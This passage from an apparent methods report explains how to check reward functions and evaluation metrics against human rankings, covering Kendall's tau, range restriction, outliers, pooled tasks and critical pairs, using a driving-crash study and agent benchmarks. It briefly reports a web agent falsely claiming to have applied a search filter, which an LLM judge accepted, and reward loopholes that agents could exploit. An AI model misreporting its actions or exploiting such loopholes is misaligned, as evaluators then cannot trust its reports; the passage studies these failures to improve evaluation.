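- Person 1: A, B, C
- Person 2: B, C, A
- Person 3: C, A, B

Persons 1 and 3 prefer A to B, persons 1 and 2 prefer B to C, and persons 2 and 3 prefer C to A. These two-to-one majorities form a cycle, so no single order agrees with all three majorities. A metric without ties can match at most two of them, which gives a tau of at most 0.33.

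Averaging positions avoids the cycle by giving all three trajectories an average position of 2, and W is 0. Ma and colleagues ranked their agents with a Bradley-Terry model, which gives each agent a strength and assumes that agent i beats agent j with probability strength i/(strength i + strength j). With these votes, the model would also give all three trajectories equal strengths. A researcher who saw only the tie could not tell whether the people were indifferent or held strong, conflicting preferences.

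Muslimani and colleagues leave the case of several experts to future work. Even if each expert's preferences are transitive, as the Trajectory Alignment Coefficient assumes, the majority's preferences can form a cycle. Computing a separate coefficient for each expert avoids the problem.

### When people want different things

The discussion of reliability so far assumes that rankers are all estimating the same quality, with some error. Plank (2022), in *The “Problem” of Human Label Variation*, criticises treating all variation between annotators as noise, because this assumes that one correct label exists. People who rank trajectories may disagree because they have different priorities.

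Suppose six of ten people care most about a delivery robot's speed, and the other four care most about how gently it handles packages. In half of the pairs of runs, one run is both faster and gentler, so everyone agrees. In the other half, the two groups disagree. Of the 45 pairs of people, 21 are in the same group, so on average two people agree on 0.5 + 0.5 × 21/45 = 73% of the pairs of runs. Applying the constant-error formula to this figure gives an error rate of 16% per person, although nobody has made an error.

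A majority vote ranks the trajectories by speed. A metric that measures only speed has a tau of 1 with this aggregate ranking, but a tau of 0 with the ranking of each of the four people who prefer gentle handling. It reverses their order for every pair on which the groups differ. Adding more people in the same proportions makes the majority result more certain, but the aggregate still doesn't show the minority's preferences.

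Asking the same people again can show whether they disagree because of random errors or stable differences in values. Each person will repeat only about 73% of their earlier answers if the cause is random errors, but nearly all of them if it is stable differences in values. In the second case, the researcher should report a coefficient for each group, and someone has to decide whose preferences the metric should follow.

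A single person can also find more than one answer reasonable, for example because the instructions do not specify how much a scratch matters. Guerdan, Barocas and colleagues (2025) call this *rating indeterminacy* in *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems under Rating Indeterminacy*. They distinguish *forced-choice* ratings, where a rater picks one option, from *response sets*, where a rater marks every option they find reasonable. If 30% of people think that both "yes" and "no" are defensible, a forced choice makes each of them pick one, and which one they pick depends on habit. Guerdan and colleagues prove that one cannot recover the response sets from forced choices unless the instructions settle every such case, for instance by adding a "maybe" option.

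Guerdan and colleagues tested eight language models as judges on 11 rating tasks. Judges chosen by the usual forced-choice method performed up to 30% worse than judges chosen with response sets. On a task about toxic comments, Mistral Small ranked first with response sets but second to last with forced choice. Comparing the full distribution of human ratings with the judge's, which Elangovan and colleagues propose for matters of perception, does not solve this problem if the ratings are still forced choices. Guerdan and colleagues' framework also covers pairwise comparisons, so people who rank trajectories could mark both "A is better" and "equal" when they could defend either. Marking both captures uncertainty about the instructions, which differs from the incomparability of two runs discussed earlier.

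### Rankings that did not come from people

Some published checks avoid disagreement among human rankers by not using human rankings. Muslimani and colleagues told participants in a user study that they would work with a domain expert, but the expert's ranking came from the task's own score. The researchers used the same score to decide which of two reward functions was better, by training agents on each and comparing the agents' scores.

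The reference ranking was therefore free of error and matched the test by construction, so the study can show only whether the coefficient helps engineers when an expert's ranking is perfect. Rankings from real experts would make the coefficients noisier and the differences between them smaller, and the experts' preferences might differ from the score used to judge the outcome. The study does not measure how much of the benefit would remain under those conditions.

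A model used in place of human rankers also makes errors. If the vision-language model's preferences in the racing study are right 82% of the time and its errors are independent, a reward function that orders every pair correctly will have a coefficient of only 2 × 0.82 − 1 = 0.64 against those preferences.

Repeated answers from the same model are a poor guide to this ceiling. Elangovan and colleagues note that people's errors tend to be random, while a model's tend to be systematic. In their sentence task, repeated labels from Claude 3 Sonnet had an alpha of 0.96 with each other but 0.72 with the human majority. Using 0.96 as the reliability in Spearman's formula would make the reference look nearly error-free, because the formula doesn't account for errors that the model repeats every time.

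## How does the choice of trajectories change the coefficient?

The coefficient depends on which trajectories are chosen, even if the human ranking contains no errors and covers thousands of them. A metric may reliably score a delivery above a crash but fail to score a slightly better delivery above a good one. Its tau then rises with the share of easy pairs, such as a delivery and a crash, in the sample. Whoever selects the trajectories sets that share, often without meaning to.

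### Trajectories of similar quality

Psychologists met this problem, which statisticians call *range restriction*, in personnel selection. An employer who hires only applicants with high test scores can compare scores with job performance only among the people hired. The correlation in that group is usually lower than it would be among all applicants.

The correlation can fall substantially when trajectories vary less in quality. Suppose a metric's score is the sum of a part that follows true quality and an error of constant variance, and that score and quality have a Pearson correlation r of 0.8. Quality then accounts for r², or 0.64, of the variance in the scores, and error for the other 0.36. In a set of trajectories where the standard deviation of quality is half as large, the variance due to quality falls to a quarter of 0.64, or 0.16, while the error variance stays at 0.36. Quality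 now accounts for 0.16/0.52, or 31%, of the variance, and r is the square root of that fraction, 0.55.

In general,

new r = r × u / √(1 − r² + r² × u²),

where u is the new standard deviation of quality divided by the old one. This is the standard correction for range restriction, which textbooks usually credit to the psychologist Robert Thorndike. It works in both directions, so u = 2 takes 0.55 back to 0.80.

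If quality and score have a joint normal distribution, tau follows from r:

tau = (2/π) × arcsin(r),

with the arcsine in radians. An r of 0.80 corresponds to a tau of 0.59, and an r of 0.55 to a tau of 0.37, assuming that the narrower population is also normal. The metric has not changed, and neither has the size of its errors. The table applies the two formulas to other spreads.

| Spread of quality | r | Tau | Pairwise accuracy |
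|---|---|---|---|
| One quarter | 0.32 | 0.20 | 60% |
| One half | 0.55 | 0.37 | 69% |
| Original | 0.80 | 0.59 | 80% |
| Double | 0.94 | 0.77 | 89% |
| Four times | 0.98 | 0.88 | 94% |

Discarding bad runs also restricts the range. If an engineer drops the worse half of the runs and asks people to rank only the rest, r falls from 0.80 to 0.63 and tau from 0.59 to 0.42. The arcsine formula gives a tau of 0.43, which is slightly off because half of a normal distribution is not normal.

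The correction is hard to use because it needs the standard deviation of quality in both populations, and a human ranking gives only an order. Even with numerical ratings, researchers may not know how much quality varies in the population they care about. *Evaluating LLM-Based Translation of a Low-Resource Technical Language* (2026) reports a correlation of 0.75 between its best automatic metric and human judgments of translations of the ancient physician Galen, but warns that such values depend closely on the spread of translation quality, which is unlikely to be known in advance.

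The formula also assumes that the metric's errors are equally large at every level of quality. A reward function with a loophole violates this assumption, because its errors occur mostly in the runs that exploit it. Including or excluding those runs can shift the coefficient much more than the change in spread alone would.

Fixed thresholds for a "good" tau don't account for these effects. In information retrieval, the study of search engines, many researchers treat two rankings as equivalent if their tau is at least 0.9 and as noticeably different if it is below 0.8. Sanderson and Soboroff showed in *Problems with Kendall's Tau* (2007) that decisions based on such thresholds are less reliable than researchers had assumed. One reason they gave is that tau tends to be higher when the systems' scores span a wide range. In the model above, the metric with a tau of 0.59 would reach 0.9 on a population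 with nearly five times the spread.

Comparisons between metrics may be less sensitive to the choice of trajectories than the coefficients are. Ferro (2017), in *What Does Affect the Correlation Among Evaluation Measures?*, correlated eight measures of search quality with each other on seven test collections. Removing the weakest search systems changed the values of tau but left the conclusions about how the measures relate largely the same. These were correlations between automatic measures, so the result doesn't show that comparisons with human rankings would be equally stable.

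### Three groups of four

Researchers can also inflate a coefficient by choosing trajectories that differ a lot in quality. Suppose 12 trajectories fall into three groups of four: failures, mediocre runs and good runs. A metric separates the groups perfectly but orders the trajectories at random within each group.

The 12 trajectories form 66 pairs. Of these, 3 × 16 = 48 combine trajectories from different groups, and the metric gets them all right. The other 18 pairs lie within a group, and the metric gets half of them right on average. The expected number of concordant pairs is 48 + 9 = 57, so

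expected accuracy = 57/66 = 0.86

expected tau = (57 − 9)/66 = 0.73.

Spearman's rho is higher still, at 0.90 on average, because the distant pairs that it weights most heavily are the easy ones.

A tau of 0.73 is higher than the 0.67 in the car example and more than three standard deviations above the average for random rankings of 12 trajectories. The metric can separate the groups, but on a sample of 12 good runs its expected tau would be 0. An engineer who wants the best of several good runs would do as well to pick one at random.

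Computing tau separately on the 18 within-group pairs reveals the problem, although 12 trajectories are too few to measure it well. If the metric orders trajectories randomly within each group, this tau has a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 0.28. A within-group tau of 0.4 would therefore be weak evidence that the metric can make fine distinctions, even though an overall tau of 0.73 looks like strong evidence.

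*XQ-MEval* (2026), a test of translation metrics, had a similar design. It built ten artificial translation systems from translations at five widely spaced quality levels. The metrics correlated highly with human evaluation, but the paper warns that the coarse levels may have inflated the correlations. They were much lower in a finer-grained analysis.

### How the Trajectory Alignment Coefficient's sample was chosen

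Muslimani and colleagues deliberately varied the trajectories in their user study. They partially trained agents in Hungry-Thirsty, the simulated grid with food and water, and grouped the resulting runs by the number of steps without hunger: fewer than 30 for low return, 30 to 59 for medium, and 60 or more for high. They then drew four runs at random from each group.

This gives 48 cross-group pairs out of 66 (73%), as in the example above, but the groups are less distinct here. The published list has only 11 scores, which range from 1 to 29 in the low group, 43 to 56 in the medium group and 66 to 90 in the high group. The gap between the best medium run and the worst high run is 10 points, while the high runs differ by up to 24. A real reward function is therefore unlikely to separate the groups perfectly but order the runs within each group at random, so the coefficient is probably inflated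 less than in the example.

If all the trajectories come from one region of the possible states and actions, the check may miss errors in the reward function elsewhere. Muslimani and colleagues therefore recommend sampling qualitatively different behaviours, for example from partially trained agents or human demonstrations.

A flawed reward function for the same grid shows what a narrow sample can miss. Suppose it gives 1 point for every step without hunger and 0.7 points for every step on which the agent is hungry but not thirsty. The designer meant the smaller reward to encourage drinking, since a thirsty agent cannot eat. Consider three good runs and one in which the agent stays beside the water and never eats:

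| Run | Steps without hunger | Steps hungry but not thirsty | Return |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 90 | 60 | 132 |
| B | 75 | 70 | 124 |
| C | 60 | 80 | 116 |
| Stays at the water | 0 | 180 | 126 |

The reward function ranks the three good runs in the same order as the task's goal does, so tau is 1. With the fourth run included, it reverses two of the six pairs, and tau falls to 0.33. More runs like A, B and C would not have revealed the flaw, however many were added.

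A narrow sample of trajectories can miss a gross error that the metric makes outside the sample's range. A varied sample can contain so many easy pairs that the coefficient stays high even when the metric ranks trajectories within each level poorly. These are separate errors, and a researcher can check for both by drawing a varied sample and reporting agreement between levels separately from agreement within levels.

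How the agents were trained matters, as well as how well their runs score. The paper's main text describes agents partially trained with different reward functions, but its appendix says they were trained on the task's own performance measure. When agents trained on the correct measure do badly, it is mostly because they haven't finished learning. They are less likely to settle beside the water than an agent trained on a reward function that favors doing so, so a low-return group of their runs could still fail to reveal the flaw.

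The sample was also narrow because every run began in the same cell, with the food and water in the same corners. Muslimani and colleagues fixed the start because potential-based shaping could otherwise change the order of the trajectories. As a result, the coefficient provides no evidence about other layouts.

### Accuracy at different gaps

A researcher can report accuracy for each size of gap instead of choosing one mix of easy and hard pairs. This shows how large a difference has to be before the metric detects it reliably. *Rewarding DINO* does this for a model that predicts rewards from camera images, though it compares moments in a simulated robot's runs rather than whole trajectories, and its reference is the simulator's own reward function rather than a human ranking.

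With rewards in each task ranging from 0 to 1, the model correctly ordered more than 80% of pairs whose rewards differed by 0.06 to 0.7. The analysis left out pairs that differed by less than 0.01. Accuracy fell again for the largest gaps, which is the opposite of what range restriction would predict. The paper explains that two images with very different rewards can look nearly identical, such as those from just before and just after an object slips from the gripper. A larger gap in quality is easier to detect only if the metric's input shows what causes it.

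The same model did much better on expert runs than on random ones. Its average tau within a run was 0.82 overall and 0.94 on expert runs. The evaluation used ten runs of each kind per task, so these averages imply a tau of about 0.70 on random runs. On closing a drawer, a task the model had not seen in training, tau was 0.47 overall and 0.72 on expert runs, which implies about 0.22 on random ones. Rewards in random runs stay low, so their order depends on small differences. In the drawer task, rewards in random runs were almost always zero, which left very little order to predict.

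Testing the model only on expert demonstrations would therefore make it look better than it is. The paper points out that random runs matter for training from scratch, because an untrained agent behaves at random.

Reporting accuracy by gap also lets readers work out the metric's accuracy on a different mix of close and distant pairs. Suppose a metric gets 60% of close pairs and 95% of distant pairs right. Its accuracy is 0.3 × 0.60 + 0.7 × 0.95 = 84.5% on a sample where 30% of the pairs are close, but 70.5% where 70% are close. Viewers likewise agreed with Cabrero Daniel and colleagues' crowd realism score more often when the quality levels were further apart.

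### Outliers in machine translation

Machine translation researchers encountered these effects on a large scale in 2019. At the time, WMT, the yearly competition for translation metrics, evaluated each metric by the Pearson correlation between its scores for whole translation systems and those systems' average human ratings.

*Results of the WMT19 Metrics Shared Task* (Ma, Wei and colleagues, 2019) recomputed the correlations after removing the weakest systems step by step. For English to German, the word-overlap measure BLEU had a correlation of 0.969 with human ratings across all 22 systems. The correlation fell below 0.5 for the best ten systems and was negative for the best six and the best four. Much of the original correlation came from a single very bad system that scored far below the rest on both human ratings and BLEU. Ma, Wei and colleagues concluded that BLEU was no longer reliable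 for judging the best systems.

As the weaker systems dropped out, the correlations for the standard metrics showed a clear downward trend in seven of the 18 language pairs. Some other pairs, such as English to Czech, showed no strong decline, and from English to Chinese the correlations improved.

Mathur, Baldwin and Cohn (2020), in *Tangled up in BLEU*, questioned part of this interpretation. Removing weak systems raises the average quality of the rest but also leaves fewer systems, and a correlation across four systems is very unstable. To keep the number of systems constant, they moved a window of four or eight systems from the bottom of the human ranking to the top. From German to English, BLEU's correlation with human scores was 1 for the systems ranked second to fifth and −1 for the top four, although the two windows share three systems. Across language pairs, the correlation did not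 consistently rise or fall with system quality. Mathur and colleagues concluded that 10 to 15 systems per language pair were too few to tell whether metrics are less reliable for strong systems.

The effect of outliers was clearer. For English-to-German translation, YiSi-2, a metric that compares a translation directly with the source text, had a correlation of 0.92 with human ratings. Without two outliers, the correlation was −0.01. For English to Kazakh, removing outliers lowered BLEU's correlation from 0.85 to 0.58. Outliers can also make a metric's correlation misleadingly low. For English to Russian, YiSi-2 gave one poor system a very high score, and removing that system changed the metric's correlation from −0.77 to 0.13.

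To find outliers, Mathur and colleagues used the median, which extreme values barely affect. For human scores s, they calculated

MAD = 1.483 × median(|s − median(s)|)

z = (s − median(s)) / MAD

and removed any system with a z above 2.5 or below −2.5. For example, if seven robot runs have human scores of 20, 70, 72, 75, 78, 80 and 85, the median is 75 and the median distance from it is 5. The MAD is therefore 7.4. The run with 20 points has a z of −7.4 and is an outlier, while the run with 85 has a z of 1.3. The method looks only at human scores, because a system on which the metric and people disagree sharply may be evidence of a metric error and should stay in.

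Tau is much less sensitive than Pearson's r to a single outlier. Suppose a metric correctly puts the worst of 22 systems last but orders the other 21 at random. The worst system appears in 21 of the 231 pairs, so the expected tau is 21/231, or 0.09. Pearson's r can be above 0.9 on the same data if the worst system is far enough below the others. But a group of bad runs can still raise tau substantially. If four of 12 trajectories are crashes, and a metric ranks all four below the rest but orders the trajectories within each group at random, its expected tau is 32/66, or 0.48.

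Removing outliers is also riskier for trajectories than for translation systems, because a crash may be the only outlier in a sample and the run that is most important to rank correctly. Mathur and colleagues themselves caution against reporting only the correlation without outliers, since this can hide a metric's worst mistakes. Reporting the correlation both with and without outliers avoids having to choose between the two.

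According to *Mind Which Bird You Favour* (2026), researchers introduced pairwise accuracy for whole systems in 2021, and soft pairwise accuracy became WMT's official measure in 2024. Both limit the influence of one extreme system, but they still depend on how many pairs are easy.

### Pooling runs from different tasks

A sample can also be too varied because it mixes tasks. Suppose a robot attempts an easy task and a hard one three times each, and an evaluator scores all six runs on one scale:

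| Task | Run | Human score | Metric score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | A | 95 | 0.80 |
| Easy | B | 90 | 0.85 |
| Easy | C | 85 | 0.90 |
| Hard | D | 40 | 0.20 |
| Hard | E | 35 | 0.25 |
| Hard | F | 30 | 0.30 |

Within each task, the metric completely reverses the human order, so tau is −1 on both. But all nine pairs that combine an easy run with a hard one are concordant. With nine concordant and six discordant pairs, the pooled tau is (9 − 6)/15 = 0.2 and rho is 0.54, even though the metric only distinguishes the tasks and doesn't usefully measure how well the robot performs them.

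More tasks make the result more misleading, because within-task pairs become a smaller share of all pairs. A metric that reverses every within-task order has a pooled tau of 0.64 with four tasks of clearly different difficulty and three runs each, and 0.86 with ten such tasks.

Pooling tasks can also make the coefficient too low. A reward function that adds up points over every step may give higher totals to runs on harder tasks if those runs last longer. In the example with two tasks, it could then rank the runs on each task perfectly and still have a pooled tau of −0.2. Different start states cause the same problem within a single task, because a robot that starts next to the object has an easier job than one that starts across the room.

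Recent translation research provides evidence that pooling affects the coefficient. *Evaluating Communicative Success in Machine-Translated Conversation* (2026) compared automatic metrics with a checklist-based score of whether a translated conversation achieved its purpose. Across about 56,000 outputs from ten systems, four metrics had a rho between 0.30 and 0.53 with this score. Within the two strongest systems, the correlations were near zero. The metrics could mostly distinguish weak systems from strong ones, but not a strong system's successes from its failures. The study had about 5,600 scores per system, so it avoids the small samples that made the 2019 results hard to interpret.

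Pooling different source texts has a similar effect. Agrawal, Farinhas and colleagues (2024), in *Can Automatic Metrics Assess High-Quality Translations?*, found that common correlation methods mainly measure whether a metric separates good source-translation pairs from bad ones. The metrics were insensitive to small differences between translations of the same source, especially when all the translations were good. A sentence that is hard to translate affects the correlation in the same way as a hard task for a robot.

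The remedy is to compare only runs on the same task, as Tian and colleagues did, and from the same start state where that affects difficulty. In the example, leaving out the nine cross-task pairs gives a Trajectory Alignment Coefficient of −1. Averaging over tasks then makes up for the small number of runs on each. Pooling across policies is less of a problem when a researcher is choosing between policies, but the researcher should then compare the policies' averages on the same tasks.

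### Matching the sample to the use

The sample should resemble the trajectories that the metric will compare in use. If an engineer wants to discard failed runs automatically, the sample should contain both failures and successes, and the metric needs to match how people rank failures against successes. If the metric will choose among finished policies, the runs should come from policies good enough to be candidates. A reward function for training has to work at every level of performance, since the agent starts out incompetent and improves, so the researcher should check each level separately.

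If the mix of runs in the sample differs from the mix in the intended use, the researcher can reweight the results. For example, if 10% of runs in use are failures, 20% are mediocre and 70% are good, two randomly chosen runs come from the same group with probability 0.1² + 0.2² + 0.7² = 0.54. The metric that separates the three groups perfectly and guesses within them then has an expected accuracy of 0.46 + 0.54/2 = 0.73. Its expected tau is 0.46, compared with a tau of 0.73 in the balanced sample of 12.

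Reweighting needs a reasonable estimate of the accuracy within each level, which four runs per level cannot provide. A researcher who can use only 12 trajectories and cares most about the order of the good ones could instead choose two failures, two mediocre runs and eight good runs. This raises the number of pairs among the good runs from 6 to 28. For a metric that orders the good runs at random, it cuts the standard deviation of tau on those runs from 0.49 to 0.29. The check may still catch a gross error like the reward for standing beside the water, if at least one of the four weaker runs shows that behaviour.

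## Can a high coefficient hide disagreement on the trajectories that matter most?

Yes. Suppose a person ranks 12 trajectories, and a metric agrees on every pair except those among the best four, which it puts in exactly the opposite order. Four trajectories form six pairs, so the other 60 of the 66 pairs are concordant. The four differences in position are 3, 1, 1 and 3, and their squares add up to 20. This gives

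accuracy = 60/66 = 0.91

tau = (60 − 6)/66 = 0.82

rho = 1 − 6 × 20/(12 × 143) = 0.93.

All three look excellent, and tau is almost four standard deviations above the average for a worthless metric. But an engineer who uses the metric to pick the best run gets the one the person ranked fourth.

A metric that instead reverses the worst four runs has the same three values. It ranks the best run first but puts the worst one above three less serious failures. Even rho is the same for both metrics, because it weights a pair by how far apart its members are in the ranking, not by where in the ranking they are.

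The coefficients hide these errors because all pairs count equally and few pairs are critical. The best k of n trajectories form k(k − 1)/(n(n − 1)) of all pairs, or roughly (k/n)². The best four of 12 trajectories therefore form only one in 11 pairs. The error is even harder to see in a larger sample, where reversing the order of the best four gives a tau of 0.97 with 30 trajectories and 0.998 with 100.

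Errors near the top are also likely in practice, because the best candidates are often close in quality. A metric can separate distinct groups but order the candidates within each group at random, as in the example with three groups of four. *A Critical Look at Meta-evaluating Summarisation Evaluation Metrics* (2024) describes this pattern for ROUGE, a measure of text overlap whose correlation with human judgments is moderately strong on standard benchmarks but near zero when the systems' scores are close.

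A high tau rules out some gross errors. Suppose a metric reverses two trajectories that are k places apart in the human ranking. For every trajectory between them, the metric must also reverse at least one pair, because it cannot rank that trajectory both below the better one and above the worse one. Counting the original pair, that makes at least k discordant pairs. If the metric ranks the worst of n trajectories above the best, there are at least n − 1 discordant pairs, and without ties tau is at most 1 − 4/n. This limit is 0.67 for 12 trajectories, 0.87 for 30 and 0.96 for 100. A tau of 0.82 therefore proves that the metric does not rank the worst trajectory above the best when there are 12 trajectories, but not when there are 100.

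### The parked car and the gamble

In the car example from Muslimani and colleagues, success is worth 10, staying parked 0 and a crash −50. Only one of the six pairs is discordant, the one that compares the parked car with the gamble, which has a 10% risk of a crash. The five correct pairs mostly involve obvious preferences, while the discordant pair depends on how much danger is acceptable.

The five correct pairs are also weaker evidence than they seem. The gamble is a mixture of success and crash, so its expected return always lies between theirs. Any reward function that ranks success above a crash therefore also ranks success above the gamble and the gamble above a crash. If it ranks the parked car between success and crash as well, only the comparison of the gamble with the parked car can be wrong, so tau is at least 0.67. With a crash return of −1, for example, the reward function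 would rank driving above parking even at a 90% risk of a crash, since 0.1 × 10 − 0.9 × 1 = 0.1, and tau would still be 0.67.

A reward function that makes the agent too cautious can have the same tau. Suppose the costs of fuel and time outweigh the reward for arriving, so that a successful drive has a return of −1. The reward function then ranks the parked car first, followed by success, the gamble and the crash. Only success and parked are in the wrong order, so tau is again 0.67. An agent that maximises this reward never leaves its parking space, which is useless but harmless. We therefore can't tell from tau alone whether an agent will stay parked or take the gamble.

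### Published driving rewards that prefer a crash

A more direct test is to pick a pair of trajectories that almost everyone would rank the same way and check whether the reward function ranks them that way too. Knox, Allievi and colleagues (2021) did this with reward functions from published research in *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving*. They compared a car that drives well until it crashes halfway to its destination with one that stays safely parked, and presumed that any appropriate group of stakeholders would prefer the parked car.

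Knox and colleagues reviewed 19 publications and examined 10 of them in detail, relying heavily on correspondence with the researchers who wrote them. Nine of the 10 gave enough information to calculate returns for both the crash and the parked car. Seven of the nine reward functions gave the crash a higher return, and the other two gave the parked car a higher return. They did not calculate returns for the other nine publications, but expected a similar proportion of errors. The calculations leave out discounting, although nearly all the publications used it in training.

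Such a reward function is easy to write by accident. Suppose a car earns one point for every 100 metres of progress and loses 20 points for a collision. On a 10-kilometre route, a car that crashes halfway has a return of 50 − 20 = 30, while the parked car has a return of 0.

The two reward functions that passed failed a stricter test, which looks for the *indifference point*: the probability of success, p, at which the reward function values a risky drive and a parked car equally. In the car example,

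10p − 50(1 − p) = 0,

so p is 5/6, and the reward function accepts any crash risk below one in six. Knox and colleagues convert this into a distance:

kilometres per crash = (p/(1 − p) + 0.5) × length of the route.

The 0.5 accounts for the half of the route that the car covers before it crashes. On a 10-kilometre route, the example gives (5 + 0.5) × 10 = 55 kilometres per crash.

Knox and colleagues compared the nine reward functions with a rough estimate of the crash rate for drunk American drivers aged 16 to 17. Even under the strictest function, a car that crashes about 2,000 times as often as those drivers would be acceptable. One of the nine was for a racing video game, so real-world standards don't apply to it.

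One objection is that a large collision penalty can teach an agent to stand still before it learns to drive. Knox and colleagues reply that researchers can start from a policy that already drives reasonably well, or begin with a small penalty and raise it to its true value during training. The reward function that defines the task should still reflect the risk that people would accept.

### A pass mark or a graded score

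Knox and colleagues' check is pass-or-fail, and its main advantage is that correct pairs cannot compensate for a critical error. Suppose the parked car and the crash are adjacent in a human ranking of 12 trajectories, and a reward function reverses only that pair. The reward function fails the check but has a tau of 0.97. The check also doesn't require a full ranking or a recorded crash, since a designer can calculate the returns for a described drive. A failure also shows which of the reward function's preferences needs correcting.

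However, the two reward functions that passed show that a pass provides little reassurance. A failure alone doesn't show how serious the flaw is, although Knox and colleagues note that a strong human preference implies a severe flaw. *A Review of Reward Functions for Reinforcement Learning* (2024) found no other comprehensive framework for validating driving rewards, but considers the manual checks hard to carry out in such a complex domain. It suggests that automatically generating critical scenarios could be a first step towards automating the checks.

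The case for a graded coefficient is that designers rarely get a reward function right in one attempt, and a pass-or-fail result stays at "fail" until they fix the last error, even if a revision helped. Muslimani and colleagues (2026) asked 11 practitioners to tune eight reward weights for a simulated moon landing. All of them saw the returns for each pair of trajectories, and six also saw the Trajectory Alignment Coefficient (TAC) after every change. Agents trained on those six people's final reward functions landed on the target pad in 63% of attempts, compared with 20% for the other five. The TAC group also reported a 30% lower workload. The difference in landings was statistically significant, but its size is very uncertain because the groups were so small, with standard errors of 18 and 20 percentage points.

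A designer can reject every reward function that reverses a critical pair, then use the coefficient to compare the rest. If none passes, the coefficient can still guide revisions, but a higher value shouldn't excuse a reversal. Rank-weighted coefficients are instead meant to reflect the greater importance of some trajectories in a single number.

### Random and systematic errors with the same tau

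Two metrics can have the same tau even if one makes scattered errors and the other's errors all favour one feature, such as length, speed or visible effort. Suppose the human ranking of the 12 trajectories alternates between short and long runs, starting with a short one. The first metric reverses the order within places 1 to 3 and within places 7 to 9. The second tracks quality but adds a bonus for length, just large enough to lift each long run above the short run directly ahead of it. Each metric has six discordant pairs and a tau of 0.82.

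| Type of pair | Number of pairs | Correct with scattered errors | Correct with a length bonus |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same length | 30 | 28 | 30 |
| Person prefers the short run | 21 | 19 | 15 |
| Person prefers the long run | 15 | 13 | 15 |
| All pairs | 66 | 60 | 60 |

The metric with the length bonus makes all its errors on pairs where the person prefers the short run. If the short runs come from one policy and the long runs from another, these errors change which policy looks better. The short runs have an average position of 6 in the human ranking, and the long runs 7. Scattered errors leave both averages unchanged, but the length bonus swaps them. Rho does not reveal this problem, because it is higher for the length bonus (0.96) than for scattered errors (0.94).

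*Favi-Score* (von Däniken, Deriu and colleagues, 2024) presents a measure for this kind of error when people and a metric compare two systems' outputs on the same inputs. In one of its examples, people prefer system A on 100 inputs and system B on 100, and call 100 ties. One metric makes ten errors, all of which turn a preference for B into a preference for A, so it counts 110 wins for A and 90 for B. Another metric makes 20 errors, ten in each direction, so it correctly rates the systems as equal. The first metric is more accurate, 97% against 93%, but it wrongly ranks A above B.

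The Favi-Score is the change in A's winning margin divided by the number of errors. The metric with one-sided errors makes ten errors, which change the margin from 0 to 20, so it scores 2, the maximum. The other metric scores 0. Across real pairs of text-generation systems, von Däniken and colleagues found almost no correlation between this score and accuracy on individual outputs (rho = −0.01). COMET-22, an established translation metric, underrated a set of human translations relative to every other system in the comparison, although people ranked those translations at the top. The score is less useful with few errors, since a single error can only give ±1 or ±2.

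Systematic errors also occur in scores for trajectories. *AgentRewardBench* (Lù, Kazemnejad and colleagues, 2025) contains 1,302 trajectories of language models carrying out tasks in a web browser. Experts judged whether each trajectory succeeded, and two of them agreed on 89.3% of a subset they both labelled. The researchers compared the experts' judgments with those of the benchmarks' own rules and of language models acting as judges. On WebArena, a set of tasks on simulated websites, the success rates in per cent were as follows.

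| Agent | Experts | Rules | GPT-4o as judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 55.1 | 30.8 | 64.1 |
| GPT-4o | 42.3 | 25.6 | 50.0 |
| Qwen2.5-VL | 33.3 | 29.5 | 52.6 |
| Llama 3.3 | 22.4 | 18.4 | 27.6 |

The rules understate every agent's success rate and the judge overstates it, yet each has a tau of 0.67 with the experts' order of the four agents. Both reverse the same pair, GPT-4o and Qwen2.5-VL, because the bias differs in size between the two agents. The rules understate GPT-4o's success rate by 17 percentage points and Qwen2.5-VL's by only 4, while the judge overstates GPT-4o's by 8 and Qwen2.5-VL's by 19. The reversals could be due to chance, since they rest on gaps of 3 to 4 points over at most 100 tasks.

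### Finding the feature that errors share

*Report from the NSF Future Directions Workshop on Automatic Evaluation of Dialog* (2022) points out that correlation with human judgment does not explain why a metric differs from the human score. To find the cause, a researcher can start with an agreement table like the one for short and long runs. The table should separate the pairs by which run the person prefers, because a single figure for all pairs of runs with different lengths would combine 15 correct out of 21 with 15 out of 15 and hide the direction of the errors.

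A table works only for features that somebody thought to record, but a rank-difference plot can suggest others. Muslimani and colleagues used a parallel coordinate plot, which puts the human ranking on one vertical axis and the metric's on another, with a line joining each trajectory's two positions. Without ties, two lines cross exactly when the pair is discordant. For the metric that reverses the best four, all six crossings are at the top of the plot. For the metric with the length bonus, colouring the lines by run length would show every long run moving up one place and every short run moving down one.

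In their earlier study, 11 practitioners chose between pairs of reward functions with no help, with TAC, or with TAC and the plot. They picked the reward function that trained better agents 65% of the time with no help, 93% with TAC, and 95% with TAC and the plot. Most preferred to have the plot, and one participant said it showed exactly which trajectories were aligned. Two liked TAC alone least, and the common complaint was that it was too aggregated. The plot hardly improved their choices, but the test left little room for improvement. In 11 of the 12 pairs, agents trained with one function averaged fewer than two steps without hunger, while agents trained with the other averaged 30 to 52.

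Watching the misjudged runs can also reveal a shared cause. Lù and colleagues found that the rules rejected a correct answer about a national park because the agent gave it in a full sentence instead of just the park's name. The GPT-4o judge often accepted the agent's account of its actions. In one run, the agent claimed to have applied a search filter after several failed attempts, and the judge accepted this. In another, the agent put a box of cereal in the basket without buying it, and the judge counted this as a purchase. A trajectory can therefore score too high when the agent describes its success convincingly. *Inducing Reward-Free Judging Rubrics that Reduce Over-Crediting in Agent Evaluation* (2026) tries to reduce such errors by learning judging rules from benchmarks' programmed success checks. Where those checks reject valid runs, as the rules in Lù and colleagues' study did, a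 judge trained on them may learn to do the same.

Reading a reward function's formula can help locate disagreement with human rankings. Knox and colleagues found that 13 of the 19 publications scored how the car drove as well as the outcome, for example by penalising lane changes. Such a penalty lowers a car's score even when it changes lanes to keep away from a pedestrian. Muslimani and colleagues plan to adapt TAC to show which components of a reward function are misaligned.

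A researcher can test a suspected cause by comparing pairs of trajectories that differ in only one respect. Knox and colleagues suggest taking a trajectory with an undesirable behaviour, making the smallest change that removes it, and calculating both returns. If the original scores higher, the reward function probably has a loophole. For the length bonus, the researcher could add a pointless detour to a good run and see whether its score rises.

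Patterns in the errors need confirming because some arise by chance. If each of six independent errors is equally likely to favour long or short runs, all six will favour the same length about once in 32 cases. A researcher who checks ten unrelated features has about a 27% chance of finding at least one such pattern. It is safer to name the features before looking at the errors, or to test a pattern on new trajectories.

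### Critical pairs with their own pass mark

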